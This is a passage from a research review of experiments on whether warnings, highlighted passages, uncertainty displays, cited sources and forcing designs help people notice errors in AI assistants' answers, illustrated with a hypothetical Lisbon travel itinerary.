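Vicente and Matute also tested a more precise message in an experiment with 175 students. Students who read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong made errors on 13% of the mislabeled samples while the AI was on. The error rate was 20% for those who read that 80% of the recommendations were correct, and 29% for those who read neither message. The two messages gave the same information, and the difference between the groups that read them could be due to chance. The difference between students who read that 20% were wrong and those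 who read neither message was statistically significant in the second half of the AI-assisted trials.

A similar approach failed at Paderborn University in Germany. *Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025) reports four experiments with 131 people in total. Some participants sorted geometric shapes into two types, and others judged whether pictures were photographs or AI-generated. They worked alone in the first session and with advice from a simulated AI in the second. The advice was about 90% accurate at first, fell in steps to 45%, and then returned to 90%. Before the second session, one group received neutral instructions, while the other received instructions to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI.

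The call for skepticism hardly changed how people used the AI's advice. People told to be skeptical accepted 44% of the wrong advice, compared with 46% in the neutral group. Peters and Scharlau measured performance with d′ (d-prime), which shows how well someone tells two categories apart and is 0 for guessing. The advice improved d′ by 0.85 in the skeptical group and 0.89 in the neutral group. The skeptical group gained slightly less from correct advice and did not do clearly better when the advice was wrong. Only one of the four experiments had a result in the direction the researchers expected.

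However, the neutral group had also read that the AI might make some errors. The experiments therefore tested whether urging skepticism helps people who already know this, not whether a first mention of errors would help.

People did react to the errors themselves. TRR 318, the Paderborn research project behind the study, reports that participants in both groups trusted the AI less as its advice got worse, and that their trust didn't fully recover when the advice improved. They still accepted almost half of the wrong advice.

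The two research teams probably got different results partly because their tasks differed in difficulty. Vicente and Matute's participants could see which color was more common, and had to pass a practice test before they started. Peters and Scharlau's participants had to recognize a fake face or apply a rule for shapes that nobody had fully explained, and many found this hard without help. In the simple model of checking, a warning raises p, the perceived chance of an error, but doesn't change d, the chance that checking would find one. If d is already high, a second look may be enough. The traveler can't discover that a 22:40 train doesn't exist by looking harder at the itinerary, so her task is more like recognizing the fake faces.

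### Whether warnings make people check

None of these experiments recorded whether people looked for another source after a warning. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Effects of a Safety User Interface Bundle on Verification Intentions*. They showed 200 Chinese adults aged 60 or over screenshots of a chatbot answering two questions, one about travel or services and one about poor sleep and tiredness. Half the participants also saw a row of source labels under each answer, such as "authoritative source A", and a short panel with a warning that the answer might be incomplete or unsuitable for them and advice to check authoritative sources or consult a professional.

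| Outcome | Ordinary screenshots | With the additions |
|---|---|---|
| Intention to verify (1–7) | 4.41 | 4.72 |
| Intention to rely on the answer (1–7) | 5.03 | 4.97 |
| Perceived trustworthiness (1–7) | 5.39 | 5.20 |
| Opened a source panel at least once | 27% | 42% |

The additions increased people's intention to verify the answer by less than a third of a point and barely changed their intention to rely on it. Participants had just read advice to check authoritative sources and consult professionals when they were asked whether they intended to do those things, so some may have repeated the advice without being any more likely to act on it.

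After the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups, the odds ratio for opening the source panel was 1.76, with a 95% interval from 0.95 to 3.27, which narrowly includes no effect. The panel figures look more impressive because they record something people did, but the panel appeared below the survey questions and held only a short, neutral text. Opening it therefore showed curiosity about sources and could not have revealed an error. Yu and colleagues make the same point.

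They also report that the additions improved "trust calibration", but their index is the intention to rely minus the intention to verify, after putting both on the same scale. This index would improve even if people became more suspicious of good answers. Because the warning panel always appeared with the source labels, we also can't tell which had the effect.

Researchers could easily design a better test by repeating Yazan and colleagues' browser-tracking experiment with the warning visible to half the participants. They could then count how many in each group opened another page and how many found the chatbot's mistake. Without such a test, the claim that general warnings fail to restore checking rests mostly on studies of belief and advice-taking.

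### How well the review's verdict holds up

In a June 2026 review, Blanchard and colleagues judged the effects of general warnings "weakest and most mixed". They relied mainly on Kıyak and colleagues' trial and Spearing and colleagues' experiments, and didn't include the work of Nahar and colleagues, Peters and Scharlau, or Vicente and Matute.

The evidence on general warnings is mixed. Nahar and colleagues found that warnings affected belief, and Vicente and Matute found that they affected decisions, but Peters and Scharlau found no benefit from urging skepticism.

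The claim that warnings are the weakest measure is harder to support, because ranking them below other measures requires testing them all on the same people doing the same task. Bo and colleagues ran such a test. The warning did better than highlighting and the implicit answer on the logic questions, and about as well as highlighting on the jars. The review calls their paper the most direct evidence that warnings change awareness more readily than behavior, but Bo and colleagues didn't measure awareness of possible errors, and the warning did change behavior on the logic questions.

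The review also cites Spearing and colleagues' results as evidence that warnings can increase skepticism without reducing the influence of false information. That was true of the 174-word and 301-word warnings, which are much longer than anything a chatbot displays under its answers. ChatGPT's actual warning line had no measurable effect on skepticism or on the influence of false information.

The warning that ChatGPT displays had no detectable effect in either of the experiments that used it word for word, although one was too imprecise to rule out a large effect. Some other general warnings have helped a little, mainly when people were already thinking about accuracy or could judge the answer for themselves. Blanchard and colleagues point out that the company that posts a warning also advertises its product. Advertising the assistant as reliable may cancel out some of the warning's effect.

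### Seeing the same warning every day

A warning that works at first may stop working once people have seen it hundreds of times. Bo and colleagues raise this concern about their own result, citing research on alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore warnings that usually turn out to be unfounded. They suggest that disclaimers may work best for new or occasional users. Vicente and Matute cite related studies of automated detection systems, in which people responded differently to a system that mostly raised false alarms than to one that mostly missed what it was meant to detect.

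A chatbot's general warning can be expected to cause this fatigue because it appears beside every answer, whether or not the answer is right. Suppose one answer in ten contains an error that matters. A user who checks them all will find nothing wrong nine times out of ten. A user who never checks may not notice the one error, and will come to see the warning as a formality.

This argument is plausible, but the experiments don't test it. Bo and colleagues' participants typically finished in under ten minutes, and Nahar and colleagues' in about 16. Peters and Scharlau's participants returned for a second session within ten days but read the call for skepticism only once. None of these researchers followed people through weeks of ordinary chatbot use to see whether a warning lost its effect. In Vicente and Matute's second experiment, participants read the warning once, and its effect did not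 fade noticeably over the next 85 samples, which took about a quarter of an hour. This shows that people can remember a warning for a short time, but the experiment didn't test how they respond to one that is always there.

These studies offer only an indirect hint that people become habituated to warnings. Kıyak and colleagues and Spearing and colleagues used ChatGPT's own warning, which many participants had probably seen before, and found no effect. Bo and colleagues and Vicente and Matute wrote new warnings and found some effect. But the tasks also differed, and Nahar and colleagues found an effect with a warning similar to one ChatGPT users already knew. To settle the question, researchers could give the same task to regular users and to people who had never used a chatbot.

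The study in *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) can't support Todkar's claim that people overlook familiar warnings. Its 52 respondents gave 378 ratings across 24 combinations of topic, placement and persuasive wording, or about 16 ratings per combination. They rated how much the disclaimer had influenced their opinion on a scale from 1 to 5. Banners above text on AI topics averaged 3.11, which Todkar interprets as a sign that people had stopped noticing them. But people who saw no disclaimer rated its influence at 3.12, so the ratings reveal little about the influence of the disclaimers that people did see. Placement made no statistically significant difference, and the study didn't follow anyone over time.

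One of Todkar's respondents said the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased their confidence in it. This fits the finding in *Always Check Important Information!* that disclaimers about AI's limitations raised credibility. If that effect is real, noticing a warning could sometimes make people trust the answer more.

### The studies by outcome

| Outcome | Study | What the warning or instruction did |
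|---|---|---|
| Belief in the answer | Nahar and colleagues | Lowered belief in false answers slightly and left belief in true ones unchanged |
| Belief in the answer | *Always Check Important Information!* | Basic disclaimer made no difference |
| Agreement with a misleading article | Spearing and colleagues | ChatGPT's line made no difference |
| General trust in AI | Spearing and colleagues | ChatGPT's line made no clear difference; long explanations lowered trust |
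| Changing a diagnosis | Kıyak and colleagues | No detectable difference, with a wide margin of error |
| Following good and bad advice | Bo and colleagues | Improved appropriate reliance on logic questions but not on estimates |
| Repeating the AI's errors | Vicente and Matute | Fewer errors in one experiment and a weaker effect in the next |
| Performance with unreliable advice | Peters and Scharlau | Urging skepticism brought no benefit |
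| Intention to rely on the answer | Yu and colleagues | No clear difference, for a warning combined with source labels |
| Intention to verify | Yu and colleagues | Small increase, for the same combination |
| Opening a source panel | Yu and colleagues | Possible increase, for the same combination |
| Checking the answer against an outside source | None of these studies | Not measured |

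## Cues that show which part of an answer to check

A targeted cue, unlike a general warning, can single out one statement. In the simple model of checking, highlighting a passage in red raises p, the perceived chance of an error in that passage, while a link to the right page lowers c, the effort of checking it.

Suppose three of the 30 facts in the Lisbon itinerary are wrong, and a tool highlights six facts, including two of the wrong ones. Each highlighted fact has a one-in-three chance of being wrong, and the traveler can check all six for $18 instead of spending $90 to check all 30. But a traveler who checks only those six will miss the third error, which the tool didn't highlight.

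### Highlighted passages

Gosline, a research scientist at MIT, and a group at the consulting firm Accenture tested highlighting on people doing something close to their normal work. The participants were 140 research professionals at Accenture, according to *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors* by Chakraborty (2024), the firm's chief responsible AI officer. Each had 70 hours to submit two executive summaries of company profiles. They received ChatGPT's text and the prompts used to generate it, and could use as much of the text as they liked and consult any source.

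The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three versions. One had no highlighting. A second marked possible errors in orange and listed, in blue below the text, anything the prompt had included but ChatGPT had left out. A third added purple marks on text that matched the prompt and trusted sources. MIT Sloan Management Review published the results:

| | No highlighting | Errors and omissions | Errors, omissions and matching text |
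|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions detected | 17% | 54% | 48% |
| Added time, first summary | n/a | Not statistically significant | 43% |
| Added time, second summary | n/a | Not statistically significant | 61% |

People without highlighting also missed more errors than the others, by 31% on the first summary and 10% on the second. The purple marks added a lot of time with no visible benefit, perhaps because they gave people more to read without showing them anything to fix.

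People caught more omissions with the tool, which is encouraging because omissions are so hard to catch. But they still missed about half, even though the tool had already found the omissions and listed them under the text. The tool also checked only for things that the prompt had mentioned. A similar tool would flag booking rules missing from the itinerary only if the traveler had asked for them, and she might not have known to ask.

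The experiment also shows what good highlighting can do, but people helped produce the highlights, so it doesn't show whether a product could do the same. An automatic version would need a reliable source to compare each statement with. Companies may have one for their own clients, but an assistant that answers questions about anything usually doesn't.

Highlighting had no significant effect on how much participants trusted AI tools or wanted to use them. It also made almost no difference to whether they felt more aware of the kinds of errors to look for. Gosline, quoted in Stackpole's *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps*, takes this as a sign of overconfidence. But the participants may have judged their own awareness correctly. Someone can correct the sentences marked in orange without learning what kinds of mistakes AI makes, in which case the benefit would end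 when the highlights were removed.

### Why an unlikely word may be correct

Without a reference source, a tool can look for signs of doubt in the model itself. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token and then picks one, so a tool can color the tokens that had a low probability. Many words consist of several tokens, and one common method averages them:

> u = 1 − exp[(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n]

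Here u is the word's uncertainty, n is its number of tokens, and p₁ to pₙ are their probabilities. If the model writes "Alfama", a neighborhood in Lisbon, as two tokens with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, the word's uncertainty is about 0.37.

This number measures how predictable the word was, not whether the statement is true. *SpanUQ* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Marie Curie was a Polish physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1901." The word "physicist" has fairly high uncertainty even though it is correct, because the sentence could have continued in other ways. The error is the year, which should be 1903. In the itinerary, a café's name might turn bright red just because Lisbon has hundreds of good cafés. A false statement can also be highly predictable, for example if it repeats a common misconception.

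Programmers run into the same problem when a tool highlights low-probability code. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* that a model naming a new variable has many reasonable choices, so any name it picks has a low probability. In one of their examples, the highlighting fell on a correct function name, while the mistake was a 1 that should have been −1.

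In one study, 30 programmers completed tasks with AI-written code that had no highlighting, highlighting on low-probability tokens, or highlighting on tokens a programmer would probably need to change. Highlighting low-probability tokens was no better than highlighting nothing. Highlighting likely edits helped people finish faster and make more targeted changes. However, the researchers knew which edits were likely because they had already paid nine other programmers to correct the same code. A tool for new code would have to predict the edits from past ones.

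Zhang and colleagues use a different signal, which is whether the model gives the same answer when asked again. They had Qwen3-14B, a small open model, answer each question once and then 20 more times with more randomness. Another language model split the first answer into separate claims and judged whether each of the 20 other answers supported a claim, contradicted it or didn't mention it. The uncertainty of a claim is then:

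> u = contradicting answers / (supporting answers + contradicting answers)

If 12 of 20 extra answers give a different time for the last train, four give the same time and four don't mention it, the uncertainty score is 12/16 = 0.75. Generating the extra answers is slow and expensive, so the researchers also trained a small add-on that estimates the score from the model's internal activity while it writes a single answer.

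Five people then checked 2,000 of the claims against outside sources. Among claims with an uncertainty score of 0.5 or more, 77.7% were false. Among claims with lower scores, 8.6% were false, typically because the model had made the same mistake every time. The score therefore helps users find false claims, but a user who relied on it alone would reject some true claims and accept some false ones.

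### Whether uncertainty displays help people

Better scores help only if people respond to them well. Red marks helped in Spatharioti and colleagues' car experiment, where they tended to fall on incorrect figures. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) reported less encouraging results from a newer experiment. In it, 192 people answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions using prepared answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. Participants could open the links in each answer or search the web in a panel beside it.

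One group saw no uncertainty information, and another saw a single percentage for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, with a percentage for each. The last group saw words shaded red according to their token probabilities.

| Display | Agreed with the AI | Opened a link | Searched the web | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 56% | 34% | 66% |
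| One percentage | 66% | No significant change | No significant change | 62% |
| Diagram of arguments | 67% | 32% | 25% | 65% |
| Shaded words | 73% | No significant change | No significant change | 65% |

The shaded words made people agree with the AI more often, both when it was right (89%, compared with 83% without shading) and when it was wrong (57%, compared with 52%). Some participants said the shading showed them where to look, but others called it "visual noise".

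The diagram reduced checking without changing how often people agreed with the AI. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people studied the diagram instead of looking elsewhere. People who saw the diagram targeted their checks better, searching the web for 34% of the questions the AI got wrong and 16% of those it got right. Without any uncertainty display, people searched about as often whether the AI was right or wrong. But the sizes of these effects are doubtful, because the paper's separate analyses report quite different rates of link clicking for the same group.

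None of the displays made people significantly more accurate. The questions may have been too hard for checking to help much, and the model's confidence percentages were often high when it was wrong. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites an earlier finding that confidence scores can bring people's trust closer to the AI's real accuracy without improving their decisions. If ten answers each show an accurate confidence score of 70%, a user can expect about three to be wrong but doesn't know which ones.

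This controlled study used prepared answers and a visible search panel, so it doesn't show what people do with confidence displays in a product they use every day.

### "I'm not sure, but"

An assistant can also express doubt in words. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested two ways of doing this with 404 people. Each person answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any resource. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers had taken these answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, and four of the eight were wrong.

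For one group, half of the AI's answers began with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For another, half began with an impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". A third group saw the answers without any such phrase, and a fourth had no AI.

| | No expression of doubt | "I'm not sure, but" | "It's not clear, but" | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 81% | 75% | 78% | 58% |
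| Final answer was correct | 64% | 73% | 68% | 74% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | n/a |

The first-person wording ("I'm not sure") significantly reduced agreement with the AI and increased accuracy. The impersonal wording ("It's not clear") had smaller effects in the same direction, which could be due to chance. The two wordings didn't differ significantly on either measure, so the experiment is weak evidence that the first-person wording works better. People who saw the first-person wording were also less willing to use the system than people in either of the other AI groups.

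Expressing doubt may also have led to some checking. People in the first-person group said they had done their own web search for 34% of the answers that expressed doubt and 23% of those that didn't. But their recorded clicks on the AI's links did not differ significantly between the two kinds of answer. People in all the AI groups also reported using the links about twice as often as they actually clicked one. One participant explained that they assumed an answer was right if a link's title agreed with it.

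The researchers placed the expressions of doubt at random, so an answer that began with "I'm not sure" was no more likely to be wrong than one that didn't. The phrase therefore worked by making people more cautious in general. This caution helps when half the answers are wrong. In the first-person group, an expression of doubt raised people's accuracy from about 44% to 52% when the AI was wrong and lowered it from 92% to 89% when the AI was right. If these rough estimates held elsewhere, random expressions of doubt would lower overall accuracy once the AI was right more than about three-quarters of the time.

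A real assistant would need to express doubt mainly when it is likely to be wrong. Kim and colleagues cite research showing that earlier language models did this poorly. If an assistant says "I'm not sure" before every answer, the phrase works as a general warning rather than a targeted cue.

### Explanations and sources

Most assistants explain their answers, and many add links. Three of the same researchers and two colleagues measured the separate effects of explanations and links in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. In their main experiment, 308 people each answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. They saw an AI's answer with an explanation, three links, both or neither. Half the answers were wrong. Participants could open the links but were asked not to search elsewhere.

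| What came with the answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Both | 80% | 77% |

When answers came without explanations or sources, people agreed more often with wrong answers than with right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones, which is what appropriate reliance requires. But when an answer had both an explanation and sources, as it often does in real products, the explanation canceled most of the sources' benefit on wrong answers.

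An explanation can raise confidence without helping users check the answer, because the model can write a fluent argument for a right or a wrong answer. The researchers produced their wrong explanations by asking ChatGPT why the wrong answer was correct.

A contradiction within an explanation can reveal that it is wrong. Three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. According to one, more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it also gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. Dividing the first figure by the second gives roughly half. People agreed with 70% of the self-contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of the other wrong ones. The researchers hadn't planted the contradictions, and they occurred in only three questions, so something else about those questions may explain part of the difference.

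Some explanations are easier to check than the answer itself. Passi and colleagues describe an AI that decides whether a maze has a route to the exit. If it only answers yes, the user must solve the maze to check, but if it draws the route, she can just look at whether the line crosses a wall. They also describe a study in which background facts reduced agreement with wrong answers from 61% to 47%. However, the background facts also made people more confident when those facts were wrong.

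### Citations that don't support the claim

The sources in the experiment with 308 people were unusually good. The researchers took them from Perplexity, an AI search engine, and found that all were real and relevant and tended to be accurate. People who opened a source therefore had a fair chance of noticing when the AI was wrong, and 45 participants said they had rejected an answer because it conflicted with a source.

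Links in everyday products can be worse. A model that writes a reference from memory may invent it. A product that searches the web first can link to real pages, but the model may still cite a page that doesn't support the claim. The researchers cite a test in which AI search engines often gave inaccurate citations and unsupported statements, and a medical case study in which ChatGPT made up sources.

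A broken link is easy to notice. In the researchers' earlier interviews, one participant became less confident when some of ChatGPT's links didn't open or weren't relevant. A working link to a respectable page is more misleading if nobody reads the page. Suppose the link for the itinerary's 22:40 train goes to the railway's official website but opens the weekday timetable. The citation looks correct, and the traveler may repeat her earlier mistake even if she clicks it.

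Of the 308 participants in the experiment, 189 never opened a source. Yet links made people more confident in their final answers even when the AI was wrong (5.43 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.92 for an answer with no support). Some said the presence of sources made an answer more credible.

When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open them. The people who opened one may already have been more careful, so opening a source may not explain the whole difference. Most answers from people who opened a source were still wrong. A link makes the evidence easier to reach, but the reader still has to find the relevant sentence and see that it contradicts the AI.

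The click data on Google's AI summaries don't show how often the cited sources support the summaries or reveal errors in them.

### Telling users where the system tends to fail

A company may know that its system does badly on certain kinds of request without knowing which answers are wrong. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested whether sharing that knowledge helps. They recruited 225 people to spot fake hotel reviews, label satellite images or identify birds. A third of them worked alone, a third saw suggestions from a simulated AI, and a third saw the same suggestions with notes on the kinds of case where the AI did badly, for example that it was 20% accurate for this type of item.

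Each person judged 30 items. The AI was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary ones, but on only three of the ten that came with notes. People who saw the notes judged the reviews and the birds significantly more accurately than people working alone, but not the satellite images. Their overall accuracy wasn't significantly higher on any of the three tasks than that of people who had the AI without notes.

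The notes helped most when people could act on them. The AI often confused two species of woodpecker that people could tell apart by themselves. People who saw only the AI's suggestions did worse on these birds than people working without AI, and the notes removed that disadvantage. The notes made no significant difference for hotel reviews with many exclamation marks. People knew that the AI was probably wrong about these reviews and could have improved by choosing the only other answer, but the researchers suggest that they were unsure whether to override the AI.

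These experiments tested classification, but a similar note could work for generated text. The Lisbon traveler could read "This assistant often gives weekday times for Sunday trains" and know which fact to check and what mistake to look for. The company would first have to find the pattern through testing, then update the note whenever a new model made different mistakes.

### Errors that the cue misses

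If people take unmarked text to be safe, a cue that exposes some errors can hide others. The results from Zhang and colleagues give an idea of how many errors a highlighter might miss. A tool that highlighted every claim with an uncertainty of at least 0.5 would have made these choices among the 2,000 claims that people checked, compared with a tool that used a cutoff of 0.2:

| Cutoff | Claims highlighted | True claims highlighted | False claims left plain |
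|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 291 | 65 | 147 of 373 |
| 0.2 | 438 | about 156 | about 91 of 373 |

The higher cutoff misses 39% of the errors. The lower one misses about 24%, but it highlights more than twice as many true claims, which could lead people to ignore the highlighting. No cutoff catches mistakes that a model repeats every time. If the weekday timetable appeared often in the model's training data and the Sunday one rarely, the model may give 22:40 in all 20 answers, and the tool won't highlight the time.

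In the example with 30 facts, the 24 plain ones contained one error, a rate of about 4%. When a mistake could be as serious as missing the last train, checking was worthwhile if the error rate was above 2.5%. The traveler should therefore still look up the train, but she may not if she takes the lack of red to mean that someone has checked it.

There is little direct evidence on whether people make this mistake. The Accenture researchers planted some errors without highlighting them, but didn't report separate results for those errors in their article. Cabrera and colleagues say that people relied more on the AI for items without notes, but the difference on those items from people who had the AI and never saw notes wasn't statistically significant. Relying more on the AI would also have been sensible for those items, because it was right 95% of the time.

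In the experiment on expressions of doubt, wrong answers without such a phrase did not become more convincing when other answers had one. People who saw impersonal wording on other answers got these questions right about 33% of the time, the same as people who saw no expressions of doubt. People who saw first-person wording got about 44% right, so doubt about some answers may have spread to the rest. Villavicencio and colleagues found that agreement increased when some words were shaded, which suggests the opposite effect. They interpret the increase as reassurance, but they didn't test whether the unshaded words caused it.

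A tool could reduce the risk by showing which text it has compared with a source and which it hasn't assessed. Accenture's purple marks did roughly that, but the people who saw them took much longer than those who saw only the orange and blue marks, and found no more omissions.

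## Designs that make the user do something first

Highlights and links let the user decide whether to check. Other designs add friction, a required step before the user receives or uses the output. If people check more with this step than with the same assistant without it, one-step delivery was part of the reason they weren't checking.

The user's step can come before she sees the answer, within the answer, or before she can use it. The Lisbon assistant could make the traveler sketch her own plan for Sunday before it shows her one. It could leave the time of the last train blank for her to fill in. Or it could show the whole itinerary but not let her save it until she has opened the timetable.

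### Deciding before seeing the AI's advice

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied "cognitive forcing", an idea from medicine, to AI advice. A cognitive forcing function is a step at the moment of decision that interrupts quick, habitual judgment and makes a person reason about the case. In a hospital, it could be a checklist or a requirement that the doctor exclude another diagnosis first.

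The researchers showed 199 people pictures of meals. For each meal, people had to remove the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and choose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavor. A simulated AI suggested what to swap, and it identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people worked without it. Others saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, in some cases with a confidence percentage. The three forcing designs worked as follows:

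- **On demand:** the suggestion appeared only if the person clicked a button.
- **Update:** the person decided alone, then saw the suggestion and could change the decision.
- **Wait:** the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: removed the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI wrong: removed the ingredient the AI chose | n/a | 64% | 48% |
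| All questions: removed the right ingredient | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance, but when the AI was wrong, users still did much worse than people without AI. The designs also didn't make people more accurate overall. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, and the improvement on those alone should have raised overall accuracy by almost five points, but overall accuracy rose by only one. This implies that accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right. That is a rough estimate from the published averages, and the fall could be due to chance.

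The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show whether deciding first is better than simply waiting.

Buçinca and colleagues also report a trade-off: people handled the AI's errors best with the designs they liked and trusted least. But the average ratings were close. On a five-point scale, people rated their wish to use the forcing designs at 3.62 and the immediate suggestions at 3.78, a difference that could be due to chance. They did find the forcing designs significantly more complex. The evidence for the trade-off comes mainly from correlations between ratings and performance, which may arise because people who trust AI both rate it highly and follow its mistakes, whichever design they use.

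The benefits may also depend on the user. The researchers divided participants by "need for cognition", or how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct swaps from 2% to 11% among high scorers and from 3% to about 6% among low scorers. Only the high scorers' increase was statistically significant. But both groups got much better at choosing which ingredient to remove, so the evidence that forcing helps one group more is weak. The high scorers liked and trusted the forcing designs less than the immediate suggestions, even though forcing helped them.

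Forcing designs have been less successful in other experiments. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites one in which AI recommendations biased 373 people's judgments about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and three forcing designs failed to reduce that bias.

### Writing something before the AI will write

In *Who Thinks First?*, Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) tested a required step with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro chatbot. Most of the researchers work at Google DeepMind. Their design, Engage-to-Unlock, starts the chatbot in a mode that discusses the user's essay but doesn't write it. A second mode, which writes text on request, becomes available once the draft contains a position and at least one argument for it. Another language model checks whether the draft qualifies, and a circle shows the user's progress.

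The experiment had 398 participants, who each wrote at least 200 words about the four-day workweek using summaries of four studies. There were four groups:

- 99 people had no AI.
- 98 had an ordinary chatbot that would write text from the start.
- 107 had Engage-to-Unlock.
- 94 had a matched delay, in which the writing mode became available after the same time as for someone in the Engage-to-Unlock group, whatever they had written themselves.

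Everyone then judged eight AI-written passages about the same studies, without AI help. Half the passages misreported the evidence or drew a conclusion it didn't support.

| | No AI | Ordinary chatbot | Engage-to-Unlock | Matched delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent writing | 22.6 | 23.3 | 28.0 | 27.6 |
| Minutes spent judging passages | 21.0 | 22.2 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Messages sent to the chatbot | n/a | 3.4 | 7.7 | 5.4 |
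| Share of essay text matching the chatbot's | n/a | 47% | 27% | 25% |

People with Engage-to-Unlock put more of their own work into the essay than people with the ordinary chatbot, and they reported more effort (5.15 compared with 4.47 on a seven-point scale). Of the 107 people with Engage-to-Unlock, 98 unlocked the writing mode, but only 46 of those used it.

However, they were no better at finding errors. The published percentages imply that people detected about 49% of the flawed passages with both Engage-to-Unlock and the ordinary chatbot. Among the flaws they detected, the Engage-to-Unlock group more often correctly identified whether the evidence or the reasoning was at fault (90% compared with 78%). Across all the flawed passages, including those people missed, the difference in correct diagnoses (44% compared with 38%) was not statistically significant.

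The Engage-to-Unlock group judged the passages almost five minutes faster than the ordinary-chatbot group, with similar accuracy. Su and colleagues suggest that the Engage-to-Unlock group already understood the studies better because its members had worked on the essay themselves. People may instead have had a rough limit on how long they would spend on the session, so those who wrote for longer hurried through the second task. The matched-delay group wrote for just as long but judged the passages more slowly, which counts against this explanation. But the researchers recruited that group separately, and a timer fault left 14 of its members without the writing mode, so comparisons with it are less reliable.

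The researchers randomly assigned people to a chatbot that would write immediately or one that wouldn't, so they could measure the effect of the extra step. It made people think more but didn't make them better at detecting errors. Everyone was told to judge the passages and had the sources beside them, so the experiment can't show whether Engage-to-Unlock would make people check when nobody asked them to, or whether they would find errors in their own chatbot's text.

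A similar design might help the Lisbon traveler less. Writing down what she wants from Sunday would help her notice a plan that doesn't suit her child, but she still wouldn't know when the last train leaves.

### Leaving the answer unfinished

Kocaballi and colleagues made the answer itself take more effort to understand. Six designers used a tool based on GPT-4o to develop ideas for student products, first with ordinary output and then with three kinds of deliberately unfinished output. One kind hid every second word, another displayed the words slowly, one at a time, and the third replaced the idea with a cryptic metaphor.

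Some designers made good use of the unfinished output. One picked out keywords from the broken text, and another thought of ideas while waiting. A third, given a metaphor about a labyrinth, came up with a maze game and said, "I could genuinely feel my head throbbing to think". Two others rejected the unfinished output. One of them seemed to need the design most, having copied the AI's ideas word for word when they were complete.

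These are qualitative observations of six people. They all saw the versions in the same order, so the last one may have annoyed them partly because they were tired. The study also provides no evidence about errors, because the tasks had no right answers. Hiding parts of an answer may suit brainstorming, but it would make a train timetable harder to check.

For questions with a right answer, the evidence is mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which partial solutions reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but complete solutions reduced it more. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, leaving people to work out the AI's recommendation made them follow less of its advice, both good and bad.

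### Questions about the AI's plan

A plan gives users less to examine than the finished work. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) point out that people may accept a plan as uncritically as any other AI output. They tested whether requiring users to answer questions would help.

The study's 214 participants reviewed AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as summarizing a news article. Three of the plans contained a planted error (a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps) that carried over into the draft. After a first look, one group just clicked "Proceed". A second had to say what the AI had assumed in at least one step of the plan. A third had to choose the most critical step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. A fourth answered both sets of questions. Everyone then gave written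 feedback on the plan and draft, and the researchers checked whether it identified the error.

People who answered the question about assumptions changed their minds more often about whether the work was ready than those who clicked "Proceed". They also accepted fewer faulty plans than people who answered the "what if" questions. But in the raw results, overreliance did not differ significantly between any set of questions and the "Proceed" button, so the questions made people reconsider without clearly making them better at finding errors.

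The adjusted results contradict the unadjusted ones. After Ghosh and colleagues accounted for differences between people and tasks, the group that considered assumptions had less than half the "Proceed" group's odds of giving accurate feedback. The adjusted analysis reverses the order of all four groups, as well as the finding that people did worse on tasks with errors. One possible explanation is that the researchers coded accuracy backwards in one of the analyses. If the mistake is in the adjusted analysis, the question about assumptions may have worked better than the plain button. The published results don't show whether the question helped or harmed.

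Participants considered the "what if" questions more helpful, although the group that answered them had the highest rate of overreliance.

### Study modes, plan approval and clarifying questions

The best-known consumer feature that makes users do something first is study mode, which OpenAI added to ChatGPT in July 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) describes it as "step by step guidance instead of quick answers". Study mode asks questions and gives hints, and if a student demands the answer, it reminds them that working it out is a better way to learn. According to *Towards AI Agents for Course Instruction in Higher Education* (2025), Gemini's Guided Learning also explains ideas gradually and checks the user's understanding. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches study mode for ChatGPT* describes a similar mode for Claude.

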